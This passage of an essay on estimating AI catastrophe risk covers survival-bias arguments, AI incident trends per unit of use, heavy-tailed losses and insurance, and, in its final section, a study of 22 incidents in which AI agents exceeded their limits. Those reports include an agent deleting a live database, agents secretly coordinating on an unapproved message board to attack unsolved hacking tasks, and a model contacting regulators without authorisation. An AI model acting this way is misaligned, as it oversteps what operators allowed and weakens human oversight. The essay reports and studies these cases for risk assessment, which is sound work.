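Nuclear war doesn't fit the extreme case well, because a war in 1962 would have left survivors. The ratio can't exceed 1/Q. If we count observers instead of planets, and a war would have halved the number of people alive today, the clean record could lead us to underestimate the risk by at most a factor of two.

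Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, makes a more basic objection. He accepts the arithmetic about planets but argues that observers should not multiply the frequency they see by 5.5, because their survival is evidence that eruptions are rare.

Suppose the inhabitants of a planet find one eruption in eleven periods and want to know whether the true rate is 50% or 9% per period. Given that they survived, a record of just one eruption is 3.9 times as likely at the 50% rate because, as Ćirković describes, survivors on a planet with frequent eruptions tend to be those who had unusually few. But the inhabitants were 281 times as likely to survive all eleven periods at the 9% rate, so the evidence as a whole favours the lower rate by 72 to 1.

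Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history from a safe distance. She could have found Earth dead, so she can learn something from finding it alive. Earth's inhabitants know the same facts about their planet and should draw the same conclusion, even though they could never have found themselves extinct.

*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies similar reasoning to the Cold War. Imagine equal numbers of low-risk worlds, where a cold war has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and high-risk worlds, where the chance is 90%. If every surviving world has the same population, nine out of ten people born after a cold war live in a low-risk world. Someone who finds that the Cold War is over therefore has reason to think it was less dangerous than they had feared.

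Thomas expects some disagreement with one of his assumptions, that people should set their expectations by the known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers exist. But Thomas's objection seems right to me, so the rule of three still applies. Dynomight's *datasets that change the odds you exist* gives the example of someone who juggles chainsaws every weekend for a few months and declares it safe. The juggler's survival is evidence of safety, but far too weak to outweigh the obvious reasons to think the hobby is dangerous.

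### Evidence that doesn't depend on survival

Anyone who still distrusts survival as evidence of low risk can look for evidence that survival doesn't bias. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) did this for cosmic disasters that would destroy whole planets, using the times at which habitable planets form. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could stop them from forming. Earth formed rather late, which suggests that such disasters are rare.

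War games provide some evidence of this kind about nuclear war, since the players survive whatever the outcome. In 1983 an American game called Proud Prophet escalated out of control, with hundreds of millions of simulated deaths, and in 2018 a US commander described another game that ended in global nuclear war. Players may take risks that real leaders would avoid, so these results can't simply be used as the missing probability, but they do show how a limited conflict could grow. Hellman also suggests focusing on how often major crises occur, since historians can at least count them, and on making them rarer.

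AI developers can likewise measure how often individual safeguards fail, including when agents exceed their limits without doing lasting harm. This can be much quicker than waiting for a long record without catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe requires two safeguards to fail on the same attempt, and developers want to show that this happens less than 1% of the time. They would need about 300 attempts without a double failure if they watched only the whole system. If they test each safeguard separately, about 30 successes in a row for each would show that it fails less than roughly 10% of the time, and 10% of 10% is 1%.

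The shortcut works only if the safeguards fail independently. On 27 October 1962, the Soviet submarine B-59 was under attack and out of contact with Moscow because of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The same crisis was the reason that the American fighters looking for Maultsby, a U-2 pilot who had strayed into Soviet airspace, carried nuclear missiles.

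## AI incidents and AI use, 2023 to 2026

AI systems fail every day and several organisations record the failures, whereas analysts of nuclear war have almost no events to count. If we had equally good records of how much people use AI, we could check whether the rate of ordinary failures per use is falling faster than use is growing, as airlines can with crashes and flights.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure AI incidents per unit of use, as road deaths are measured per mile driven. The report's contributors come from insurers, universities and AI companies. By their measure, incidents rose 3.77-fold between 2023 and 2025 while use rose 19.26-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

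### What goes into the two indices

Nobody publishes a total for AI failures or for AI use, so Trout and colleagues combined several partial measures. They divided each measure by its 2023 value so that they could average counts of different things, such as lawsuits and banned accounts. The result is only a growth rate and can't be used to work out how often AI fails.

Trout and colleagues' incident index has four parts. The first is the number of cases involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused or nearly caused harm. The second is the number of lawsuits over such systems; they found 173 filed in the three years. The third averages three figures disclosed by OpenAI: the notices it received under the EU's Digital Services Act, the moderation measures it took on its own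 initiative, and its reports to the American centre for missing and exploited children. The fourth uses Anthropic's disclosures of banned accounts and reports to the same centre.

The usage index covers weekly users of ChatGPT, monthly users of Google's Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the tokens (fragments of text) that models process, and what businesses spend on connecting their software to AI models. Business spending counts double because the other four mostly reflect consumer use.

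Small decisions can greatly change such an index. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a feature that made shared conversations discoverable and removed the existing links in bulk. Those removals made up more than 80% of the moderation measures it took on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues left them out, which seems right, since OpenAI was dropping a feature rather than responding to tens of thousands of separate abuses. Including the removals would have made one administrative clean-up outweigh everything else in that series.

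### How firm is the 80%?

Trout and colleagues tested the result by recalculating it without each of the nine series in turn, and then without each possible pair. The ratio of incidents to use fell in 44 of these 45 recalculations. When only one series was left out, the ratio ended at between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level.

The exception uses only the companies' disclosures, leaving out the public incidents and the lawsuits. The incident index then rises 146-fold. Trout and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the 2023 data. Anthropic, for example, reported nothing to the children's centre in 2023, so its later figures can't be expressed as a multiple of that year's. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the companies' disclosures can't independently confirm the trend.

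The same tests are equally good evidence that the number of incidents rose. The incident index still ended at 2.5 or more no matter which single series Trout and colleagues removed.

Underreporting could affect most of the series, and leaving out one or two of them wouldn't reveal it. As AI failures become routine, journalists may stop covering them, and businesses have good reasons not to disclose their own. Greater public interest in AI increases reporting, but Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting has a much stronger effect on the AI Incident Database. If the share of incidents reaching the records halved between 2023 and 2025, the true fall in incidents per unit of use would be 61% instead of 80%. If the share dropped by four-fifths, there would be no fall.

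The four incident measures also count different things. A banned account may represent a prevented harm. A lawsuit may be a copyright dispute about training data, which has little to do with how often people use the finished model. Trout and colleagues argue that including prevented harms makes their estimate cautious because it inflates the incident count, but this is true only if prevented harms have grown as a share of the series since 2023. If their share is the same every year, dividing by the 2023 value cancels them out.

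Use is easier to measure, but the index may exaggerate its growth. Newer "reasoning" models produce long intermediate text before they answer, so one question can now use many times more tokens than in 2023. Google's token count also includes the AI built into its search engine. However, longer outputs can't explain all of the growth, because use still grew at least 15-fold with any one usage series removed, including tokens.

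The index also has only three annual points, and several series lack a figure for the first year. Trout and colleagues accept that this is too little data to establish a trend statistically. They say the result indicates a direction but doesn't show the absolute level of risk or how losses are distributed.

The table shows the main result and three narrower comparisons from the report. The last column shows how far incidents per unit of use would have had to fall to keep the number of incidents steady.

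| Comparison | Growth in use | Growth in incidents | Fall in incidents per unit of use | Fall needed for a steady count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined indices, 2023–2025 | 19.3× | 3.8× | 80% | 95% |
| Public incidents and business spending, 2023–2025 | 25× | about 2× | 91% | 96% |
| Lawsuits and business spending, 2023–2025 | 25× | about 3× | 88% | 96% |
| OpenAI's moderation and ChatGPT messages, 2024–2025 | 5.8× | 5.1× | 12.5% | 83% |

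In the last row, both figures come from OpenAI, and longer answers don't inflate a count of messages. That ratio fell by only 12.5% in a year, whereas the combined index fell by an average of 56% a year. Trout and colleagues think OpenAI was getting better at finding violations, which would raise its moderation figures even if each message was becoming safer. That may well be true, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase it explains. The moderation notices also come only from the EU, while the messages come from all over the world.

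The rate probably fell, since nearly every comparison suggests it did, but the size of the fall depends heavily on what one counts. The rate did not fall fast enough in any of the four comparisons to stop the number of incidents from rising.

### The counts since then

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The annual number had stayed below 100 before 2022.

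The database has grown faster in 2026. *AI Incident Roundup*, a quarterly summary of its additions, lists 101 new entries for August to October 2025, 108 and 109 for the next two quarters, and 148 for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026). The database added about 210 more from the start of August to mid-November 2026. That is about 60 a month, nearly 80% more than the 34 a month added a year earlier.

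These dates show when incidents were entered, and some of the events are years old. Atherton warns against reading clusters of entries as measures of how often harm occurs. Fake videos about an election in Kosovo led him to search local news for earlier cases, and at least 15 of the 148 entries came from that small country. Entries can therefore increase because a researcher has more time to search, even if incidents have not become more common.

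OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software instead of human editors to search news in many languages, and it finds far more incidents. Stanford HAI reports a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326. The monitor's running total, which also includes hazards that have harmed nobody yet, rose from about 17,629 in mid-September to about 19,011 on 12 November, or roughly 23 a day. This total is hard to interpret because the monitor defines incidents and hazards so broadly. Its entries for one day in November included a forged takeover bid, job cuts at the airline Qantas, and Microsoft's lobbying over parts for data centres.

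The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Here too, the number of incidents has risen, but growth in AI news is a poor measure of growth in AI use.

Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed organisations directly, which avoids some of these problems. The share reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, while the share rating their response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%. The answers are self-assessments and exclude China, but they are a reason to doubt that people are getting better at recovering from failures as fast as failures are increasing.

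Trout and colleagues' usage index stops in 2025, so there is no usage figure to compare with the newer counts. New database entries rose by nearly 80%. If use kept growing at the same pace, entries per unit of use would have fallen by about a further 60%, so the rate would have fallen while the total rose, as before.

### Cheaper attacks since September

The clearest change in 2026 is in cyberattacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers have combined cheap open models, or illegally resold access to commercial ones, with software that security professionals built to test defences. The NCSC said that AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But it found nothing new in the weaknesses the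 attacks exploited, and said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

AI can increase the total risk from familiar kinds of attack by making them cheaper. If it cuts the cost of each attempt to a tenth, an attacker can make ten times as many for the same money. At a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 raises the chance of at least one success from about 10% to 63%.

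Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses. Three weeks before the NCSC's statement, Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Which side gains more depends on whether organisations install the fixes before attackers exploit the vulnerabilities.

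The statement that the attacks were not novel covers only what the NCSC had seen by November. The agency warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), posted on 1 December, that progress in the most advanced models was changing the risk for every organisation.

Attacks like these also make incidents per unit of use a flawed measure of reliability. The measure combines cases where the AI fails, such as a chatbot inventing a legal citation, with cases where it does what a criminal wants, such as breaking into a network or cloning somebody's voice. Making a model more reliable should reduce the failures but could increase the criminal uses. Scams and impersonation are the largest group in Atherton's list for May to July, with 27 of the 148 entries.

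### Growth against decline

Trout and colleagues' figures fit the earlier model, in which exposure grows at a rate g and the hazard per unit of exposure falls at a rate d. AI use grew about 4.4-fold a year, which gives g = 1.48. Incidents per unit of use fell by about 56% a year, which gives d = 0.82. Because d is smaller than g, total incidents grew, doubling roughly every year. To hold the total steady, incidents per unit of use would have had to fall by 77% a year.

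The rate of ordinary AI incidents has not fallen faster than use has grown. Airlines' accident rate did fall faster than their traffic grew, but that traffic grew by only a few percent a year. If the index is roughly right, AI developers reduced their incident rate much faster than airlines ever reduced theirs.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the hazard of catastrophe started at 0.01% a year in 2025 and changed at the same two rates. The probability of catastrophe would be 0.4% within five years, 11% within ten and 96% within fifteen, even though each use kept getting safer.

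Use can't grow that fast for long, because fifteen years at that rate would multiply it by about four billion. If the hazard per use kept falling by 56% a year, the total hazard per year would start to shrink once use grew less than about 2.3-fold a year. If use doubled every year from the start, the chance of catastrophe in the same example would be 0.08%, however long people kept using AI.

That hopeful result assumes that safety would keep improving at the same speed after growth slowed, which might not happen if developers learn mainly from experience. Over the two years, incidents per unit of use fell by about 32% with each doubling of use. If that relationship holds, every doubling raises the total number of incidents by 37%, whether it takes five months or five years. Slower growth would then delay the increase without reversing it. With OpenAI's figures alone, the fall was only 5%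 for each doubling of messages. Three annual data points are too few to show whether safety improves with time or with use, yet the long-run total depends on the answer.

### From ordinary incidents to catastrophe

Trends in ordinary AI incidents are evidence about catastrophe risk only if the two rise and fall together, and there is little reason to expect that they do. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database added a driverless bus in Japan that hit a stone wall without injuring anyone. It also added a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly used voice-changing software and defrauded more than 20,000 people. Each counts as one incident, as would a loss of human control over AI.

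Common incidents can also hide a change in rare ones. Suppose a billion uses of AI produce 990 scams, fake images and false citations, along with 10 cases in which an agent gets around its restrictions. If developers then cut the first group to 198 while the second rises to 20, the overall rate falls by 78%, even though the failures most relevant to losing control have doubled. In Atherton's list for May to July, only 11 of the 148 entries come under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news reports into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining share of coverage while others are losing it, which a single total would not show.

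Harmless use can also lower the ratio of incidents to use. When a search engine adds an AI summary to billions of searches, incidents per unit of use fall, but an agent with access to a company's servers is as dangerous as before. The hazard of catastrophe may depend much more on what the most capable systems can do and access than on how many people use chatbots for tasks like finding recipes.

To connect the two, we would need to know which incidents are early steps towards a catastrophe, and how often such a step leads to the next. The yearly hazard from any one route is roughly

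uses × early steps per use × chance that an early step ends in catastrophe.

Suppose there are 1,000 early steps toward catastrophe a year, such as agents gaining access they were never given, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in catastrophe. The risk is then 0.1% a year. If early steps become 80% rarer per use while use grows 19-fold, as in Trout and colleagues' index, the risk rises to almost 0.4%. If more capable systems also make each early step ten times as likely to end in catastrophe, the risk reaches nearly 4%. If better monitoring instead makes each one a hundred times less likely to do so, the risk drops to 0.004%. Changes in the chance that an early step ends in catastrophe can therefore easily outweigh changes in use and in the rate of early steps per use, but that chance can't be estimated from incident counts.

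Investigators could learn something about that last term by recording how far each incident got, which safeguard stopped it and whether any others remained. An agent stopped by the first of four working safeguards is much less worrying than one that got past three and stopped only because it happened to crash. Trout and colleagues' index doesn't separate near misses from harm. Investigators would also need to measure use for the same kind of system, for instance in hours agents spend with internet access. They would need to keep their detection effort roughly constant too, because otherwise a company that starts looking harder will seem to have become more dangerous.

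Trout and colleagues recommend that governments require companies to disclose severe AI incidents, and that the US standards agency set up an anonymous, voluntary reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. They also want insurers to work with model providers to track how much each customer uses AI. Together, these measures could provide the number of incidents and the amount of use needed to calculate an accident rate. Researchers would still have to use data from systems that had not yet caused a catastrophe to estimate the chance that an incident escalates into one, and an incident involving a more capable system might escalate further.

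## How large AI losses could get: the insurers' view

Total harm could rise even with fewer incidents if the worst ones grew fast enough. Insurers have to watch for this because one enormous claim can cost them more than thousands of small ones. Trout and colleagues estimated that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% in two years, but they warn in the same report that the largest losses appear to be rising.

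### Heavy tails

The tallest adult is only a few times as tall as the shortest, but the costliest lawsuit can cost millions of times as much as the cheapest. The simplest description of such a heavy tail is a power law. If we measure each loss as a multiple of the smallest one we count, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss above x) = x^(−α).

A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 2, one loss in 10,000 is more than 100 times the smallest loss, compared with one in 100 if α is 1.

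If each of n losses has a 1 in n chance of exceeding a given size, we expect about one of them to exceed it. Setting x^(−α), the chance that a loss exceeds x, equal to 1/n gives x = n^(1/α), a rough estimate of the largest loss. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives this estimate more rigorously. The largest loss therefore keeps growing as losses accumulate, even if the technology stays the same.

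The average loss is α ÷ (α − 1) times the smallest loss when α is above 1, but it is infinite when α is 1 or less. When α is exactly 1, losses between 1 and 10 times the smallest add 2.3 times the smallest loss to the average. Losses between 10 and 100 times the smallest are a tenth as common but ten times as large, so they add the same amount, as does every further tenfold step. The total therefore grows without limit. When α is below 1, each step adds more than the one before.

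Any list of past losses has a finite average, but that average jumps whenever a new record loss occurs. Real losses also have a ceiling, since they can't exceed the total value of everything that could be lost. When the tail exponent α is below 1, the true average depends mainly on where that ceiling is, and you can't work out the ceiling from a list of small losses.

| α | Average loss | Largest of 100 losses | Largest of 10,000 losses | Chance that a record-breaking loss is over ten times the old record |
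|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 5 | 22 | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 22 | 460 | 3% |
| 1.2 | 6 | 46 | 2,200 | 6% |
| 1 | no finite value | 100 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 0.74 | no finite value | 500 | 250,000 | 18% |

In the top row, the first 100 losses would give a fair idea of how bad the next 10,000 could get. In the bottom row, the next 10,000 would typically include a loss about 500 times as large as the largest of the first 100.

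Tails this heavy occur in real data. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025), a review of the statistics that insurers use, reports an α between about 0.9 and 1.25 for claims against shipowners and other marine businesses. *Power laws* gives an α of about 0.8 for 119 wars between 1816 and 1980, ranked by battle deaths relative to population. But it also notes that power laws do not apply everywhere. The sizes of American wildfires, for example, may follow one over a wide range but not among the largest fires, which are rarer than the smaller ones would suggest.

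A small drop in α makes the largest losses much more common. With α = 1.5, one loss in a billion is more than a million times the smallest loss. If α falls to 1.2, one in 16 million is that large, so such losses become about 63 times as frequent. Even if the number of incidents also fell by 80%, there would be nearly 13 times as many of these losses as before. The number of incidents would have to fall by more than 98% to offset the change in α.

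Such a change would be hard to notice, because losses more than ten times the smallest would only become twice as common. The statistical error in an estimate of α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of losses, so distinguishing 1.5 from 1.2 with reasonable confidence takes about 160 losses of known cost from each period. Public records of AI incidents lack the detail that insurers need for pricing, according to Trout and colleagues, so they can't yet be used to determine α for AI.

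### From a refund to wrongful death

Trout and colleagues offer examples in place of such a measurement. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. In 2025 a solar company in Minnesota sued Google over false statements by its AI search feature, which had allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. In 2026 families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death suits against AI companies, and Trout and colleagues expect that each could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

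The examples are weak evidence that the tail has become heavier. Trout and colleagues picked them by hand, and several are claims that no court has yet decided. More incidents would also raise the record loss even if α stayed the same. By their index, incidents rose 3.8-fold between 2023 and 2025, which at an α of 1.2 would roughly triple the largest expected loss. The increase from a refund to tens of millions is much larger, but a single chatbot case doesn't establish how large AI losses could have been in 2022.

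Their argument based on AI's current abilities is stronger. One mistake by an agent that moves money or changes software can do far more damage than a wrong answer from a chatbot, which misleads one customer at a time. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, which could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. This showed that a much larger loss had become possible, though it was not itself a loss. Trout and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI agents' abilities improved faster than their reliability.

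### Many customers, three suppliers

A small flaw in a model can cause large losses if thousands of businesses depend on it. Trout and colleagues say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. The figure comes from a 2025 survey of business use by the investment firm Menlo Ventures and is best treated as rough. Trout and colleagues also list the share of AI agents that rely on these three companies among the things nobody systematically tracks.

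*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, distinguishes individual customers' ordinary claims from a failure that affects all customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers whose claims average $1,000 a year each, or $10 million in total. Each year there is also a 1% chance of a flaw in a shared model that costs every customer $50,000. The flaw adds only $5 million to the insurer's average yearly claims, but in the year it happens the insurer owes an extra $500 million. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, points out that adding up average losses gives the right average even when the losses are connected. But that average doesn't show how bad the worst year could be.

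AI agents also share suppliers other than the model companies. Three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing that AI agents run on, and many agents use the same software to connect to other tools. Researchers have also demonstrated malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another. Shared causes can also be legal, since one court ruling could make thousands of companies liable at once.

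Several things limit the damage. Each model company offers several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from a rival company. Security researchers found most of the known flaws before attackers used them at scale. Developers also rebuild much of their software every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to spread. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model about a week after releasing it because users found the model excessively flattering. These protections work best against faults that people notice quickly. A backup model also helps less if it makes the same mistakes.

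### What insurers can cover

Insurance works by pooling losses across many customers. If the losses have a light tail, their total stays close to the average loss times the number of customers, so premiums can cover it. If the tail is so heavy that its exponent α is below 1, the typical total for n customers grows as n^(1/α), which is faster than premium income. At an α of 0.74, doubling the number of customers multiplies the typical total loss by about 2.6 but only doubles premiums, so a larger insurer would be less safe than a smaller one.

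For now, insurers that cover AI mostly protect themselves by limiting payouts to tens of millions of dollars and excluding large failures at the model companies. A limit on each policy caps the insurer's total payout, but the customer bears any loss above the limit, as Gomes (2026) notes of such limits in general in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*.

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could eventually offer some cover for AI disasters costing up to $50 billion, but almost none beyond that. They put events like the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty security software update crashed computers around the world, below that threshold. They put terrorism with AI-designed pathogens and loss of control over AI above it. For comparison, they estimate that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost the United States about $150 billion and the Covid-19 pandemic about $20 trillion.

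Governments would have to cover most of the largest losses. American nuclear power already works this way. Insurers pay the first $500 million or so after an accident, the industry jointly pays roughly the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* likewise recommends private insurance for ordinary harm by agents and a public or pooled fund for failures that affect everyone.

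The $50 billion line marks what insurers can pay, which is very different from what humanity can survive. Insurers call a loss of a few hundred million dollars a catastrophe, although people regularly recover from losses of that size. No policy could pay out after human extinction. Trout and colleagues hope that insuring lesser disasters will still reduce the risk of the worst ones, because insurers would demand precautions against their shared causes.

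### Cyber losses and sudden jumps

Cyber incidents provide the closest thing to measured data on extreme losses. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for losses with a common cause. They found more than 150 events that each hit at least two organisations. Four cost about a billion dollars or more, including the CrowdStrike outage and the theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit. Because insurance payouts don't show the full cost of an event, the researchers ranked events by the number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year.

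A power law with an α of 0.74 fitted the data, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. The researchers extended the curve and estimate that an event 100 times the size of MOVEit, costing $100 billion to $250 billion, would happen about once every 206 years. They find this encouraging because five natural disasters have each cost more than $100 billion in the past 20 years, and the insurance market coped.

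The 206-year estimate is highly uncertain. It is an average over 10,000 fits to resampled data, with a standard deviation of 621 years. A few fits with extremely long waits raise such an average, so the typical wait is probably shorter. However, two curves that fall faster at the far end fitted the data slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant, and either would make the largest events rarer. Converting victim counts into dollars adds another large uncertainty. Henderson and colleagues rely on loss figures that put the CrowdStrike outage at $1.7 billion, while Trout and colleagues put its cost in the United States alone at tens of billions.

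The study has no data specific to AI, and its claims data end before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that British officials reported in autumn 2026. If AI made attacks of every size five times as common, the same curve would imply a $100 billion event about every 41 years. If AI also helped each attack reach more victims, the shape of the curve would change.

Losses might not follow a smooth curve. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models an AI system with one fluctuating quantity, such as its computing power or how independently it acts. Below a threshold, the system stays close to a safe state and causes no loss. Above it, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a very different one, so the loss can be huge. Suppose the quantity follows a bell curve with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, and the threshold is 100. The chance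 of being over the threshold at any moment is then about 2%. Raising the average to 90 increases that chance to about 16%, but the system still causes no loss most of the time.

Perrier's model contains no data, and the paper mentions a "dearth of empirical data on AI risk". The paper doesn't identify the fluctuating quantity or where the threshold lies. The heavy tail also comes largely from the assumptions, because a loss that grows as a power of the distance past the threshold follows a power law only if the fluctuating quantity does too. The model is still a useful warning about extrapolation, because a record of only events below the threshold would contain no sign of the losses above it.

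*R-BED* recommends estimating the size of extreme losses only when there is a defensible distribution to base the estimate on, which is sensible given how little data there is. Otherwise, it advises analysts to work through specific bad scenarios, including the failure of a component that many systems share.

### Where a disaster can be stopped

The size of a financial loss is a poor guide to whether people can recover from it. Societies recovered from the pandemic even though it cost trillions. But an AI that gained control of vital systems without being noticed might cause no measurable damage until nobody could stop it.

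*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides a disaster into three stages. It has to start, spread across the world, and then reach everyone or prevent the survivors from rebuilding. The paper calls the defences at these stages prevention, response and resilience. In one of its examples, terrorists release an engineered virus, the virus passes from person to person faster than health services can contain it, and it eventually reaches even isolated groups.

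The chance of extinction is the product of three chances, each given that the earlier defences have failed. If a dangerous event has a 10% chance of starting each year, a 10% chance of then spreading worldwide and a 1% chance of then becoming irreversible, the risk of extinction is 0.01% a year. The online article *Defense in depth* notes that halving any one of the three chances halves the total, whatever its size. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it's usually best to invest substantially in all three defences.

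The same stages can describe a permanent loss of control over AI, where the last stage is a failure to regain control. AI failures have so far mostly ended at the second stage, when someone noticed the problem and withdrew or repaired the system. That record is evidence of how well people respond to systems that don't resist. A misaligned superintelligence of the kind Yudkowsky fears would resist both the response and the recovery, so the chance of each failing could be close to 100%. A 10% chance that such a disaster starts would then mean nearly a 10% chance of catastrophe.

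### Do lesser disasters weaken people or teach them?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that many smaller harms from AI could add up to a catastrophe, even without one overwhelmingly powerful AI. Under this "accumulative hypothesis", the harms gradually weaken the systems that societies depend on, until a shock they could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

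Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and constant surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable financial markets crash, and people who no longer believe official information start to riot. Governments, too busy with their own crises to cooperate, drift into war.

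One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more closely connected, as the pandemic showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to expect a disaster to spread, but a much weaker one to expect that nobody would recover. The pandemic is an awkward example because people recovered from it.

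The hypothesis is easier to defend if it claims only that lesser harms make some other disaster harder to prevent, contain or recover from, rather than that they cause the final collapse themselves. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such conditions risk factors and give bad global governance as an example. If each of ten lesser AI disasters raised all three chances in the earlier example by a tenth, the yearly risk would grow about 17-fold, from 0.01% to 0.17%. If people instead learned enough from each disaster to cut all three chances by a tenth, the risk would fall about 24-fold, to 0.0004%.

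American anaesthesia and nuclear power are good examples of the second pattern. After malpractice premiums for anaesthetists rose in the 1970s, their insurers and professional society began pooling information about claims and using it to develop safer practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, according to Trout and colleagues. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage also fell, from 56% to 32%, so the worst outcomes declined faster than the rest. Nuclear operators set up their own inspection body after Three Mile Island, and serious incidents became much rarer, though Fukushima later showed that a rare accident could still be very costly.

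People can also react while a disaster is still spreading. Henderson and colleagues mention the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, when companies that had not yet been hit switched off their computers when they heard the news. They suggest such reactions may keep the largest cyber losses below what a power law predicts.

Disasters can also damage the means of recovery. After the attacks of 11 September, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which grounded airlines and halted construction projects whose loans required insurance, and governments had to step in. Trout and colleagues fear that a large AI disaster could make insurers withdraw from AI in the same way. They also report that companies sometimes hide what they learn from a failure, because a frank investigation could help people sue them.

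Medical claims led to fixes partly because each had an identifiable victim and an insurer who had to pay. Many of the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario have neither. No insurer pays when people stop trusting the news, so nobody has the same financial reason to find the cause and fix it. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, argues that a civilisation that avoids or robustly handles lesser disasters will be better prepared for the worst ones. This is plausible, but a civilisation can survive a disaster without handling it well.

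Repair also has to keep up with the technology. Trout and colleagues estimate that AI developers can apply what they learn from use in about eight months, compared with about ten years for cars. But useful claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set insurance terms and safety standards. They also say that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, so in a year the agents could be handling tasks eight times as long.

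## AI agents that exceeded their limits in 2025 and 2026

An AI agent that works on longer tasks has more chances to do something its operator never approved. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) collects 22 public incidents and 102 safety evaluations (tests of how agents behave over several steps) from January 2025 to September 2026. It also gives a method for calculating how the chance of an escape grows as an agent keeps trying.

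### The 22 incidents

Bouke included an incident if an agent had caused or tried to cause an effect outside the limits its operator had set, and if the developer, an evaluator or a public body had published its own account. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the agent caused such an effect. The other two were experiments in which the agent could affect only a sealed test environment.

Twelve incidents happened during evaluations, six in other internal tests and three during training. Only one happened in ordinary use, when an agent deleted a live database in July 2025. This is weak evidence that agents behave better with customers. Developers keep detailed records of their own tests, while customers may never notice that an agent exceeded its limits and have little reason to report it publicly.

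Seventeen of the 22 events became public between July and September 2026, when OpenAI disclosed the largest one and developers were searching their old records for others. One event from October 2025 became known eleven months later. The cluster of reports therefore probably reflects when people looked as much as when agents misbehaved.

In 13 cases the agent carried on instead of stopping or asking for help, and in five the published account doesn't mention stopping. In one of the other four, Google's Gemini broke into three real targets but stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real. In another, an Anthropic research model gave up an attack after working out that the computer it had entered was unrelated to its test. In the third, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a misconfiguration kept the run going. In the fourth, which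 was one of the sealed experiments, a Claude 4 model reported its concerns to regulators and the media without authorisation.

At least six incidents involved a task that the agent couldn't complete within its limits. Figures from the largest incident suggest how much this can matter. OpenAI was testing agents on 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. The agents set up a message board that nobody had approved, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. A never-solved task was therefore

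(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) = 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. The ratio compares tasks and can't be read as a risk per attempt, but it's far too large to ignore.

### Completion, a safe stop or an escape

In Bouke's model, an agent keeps attempting a task until it finishes within its limits, stops safely, or escapes. On each attempt, these outcomes have probabilities s, g, and e, respectively. An escape is any effect outside the approved limits, from a minor overstep to a break-in, and most escapes are far from catastrophic.

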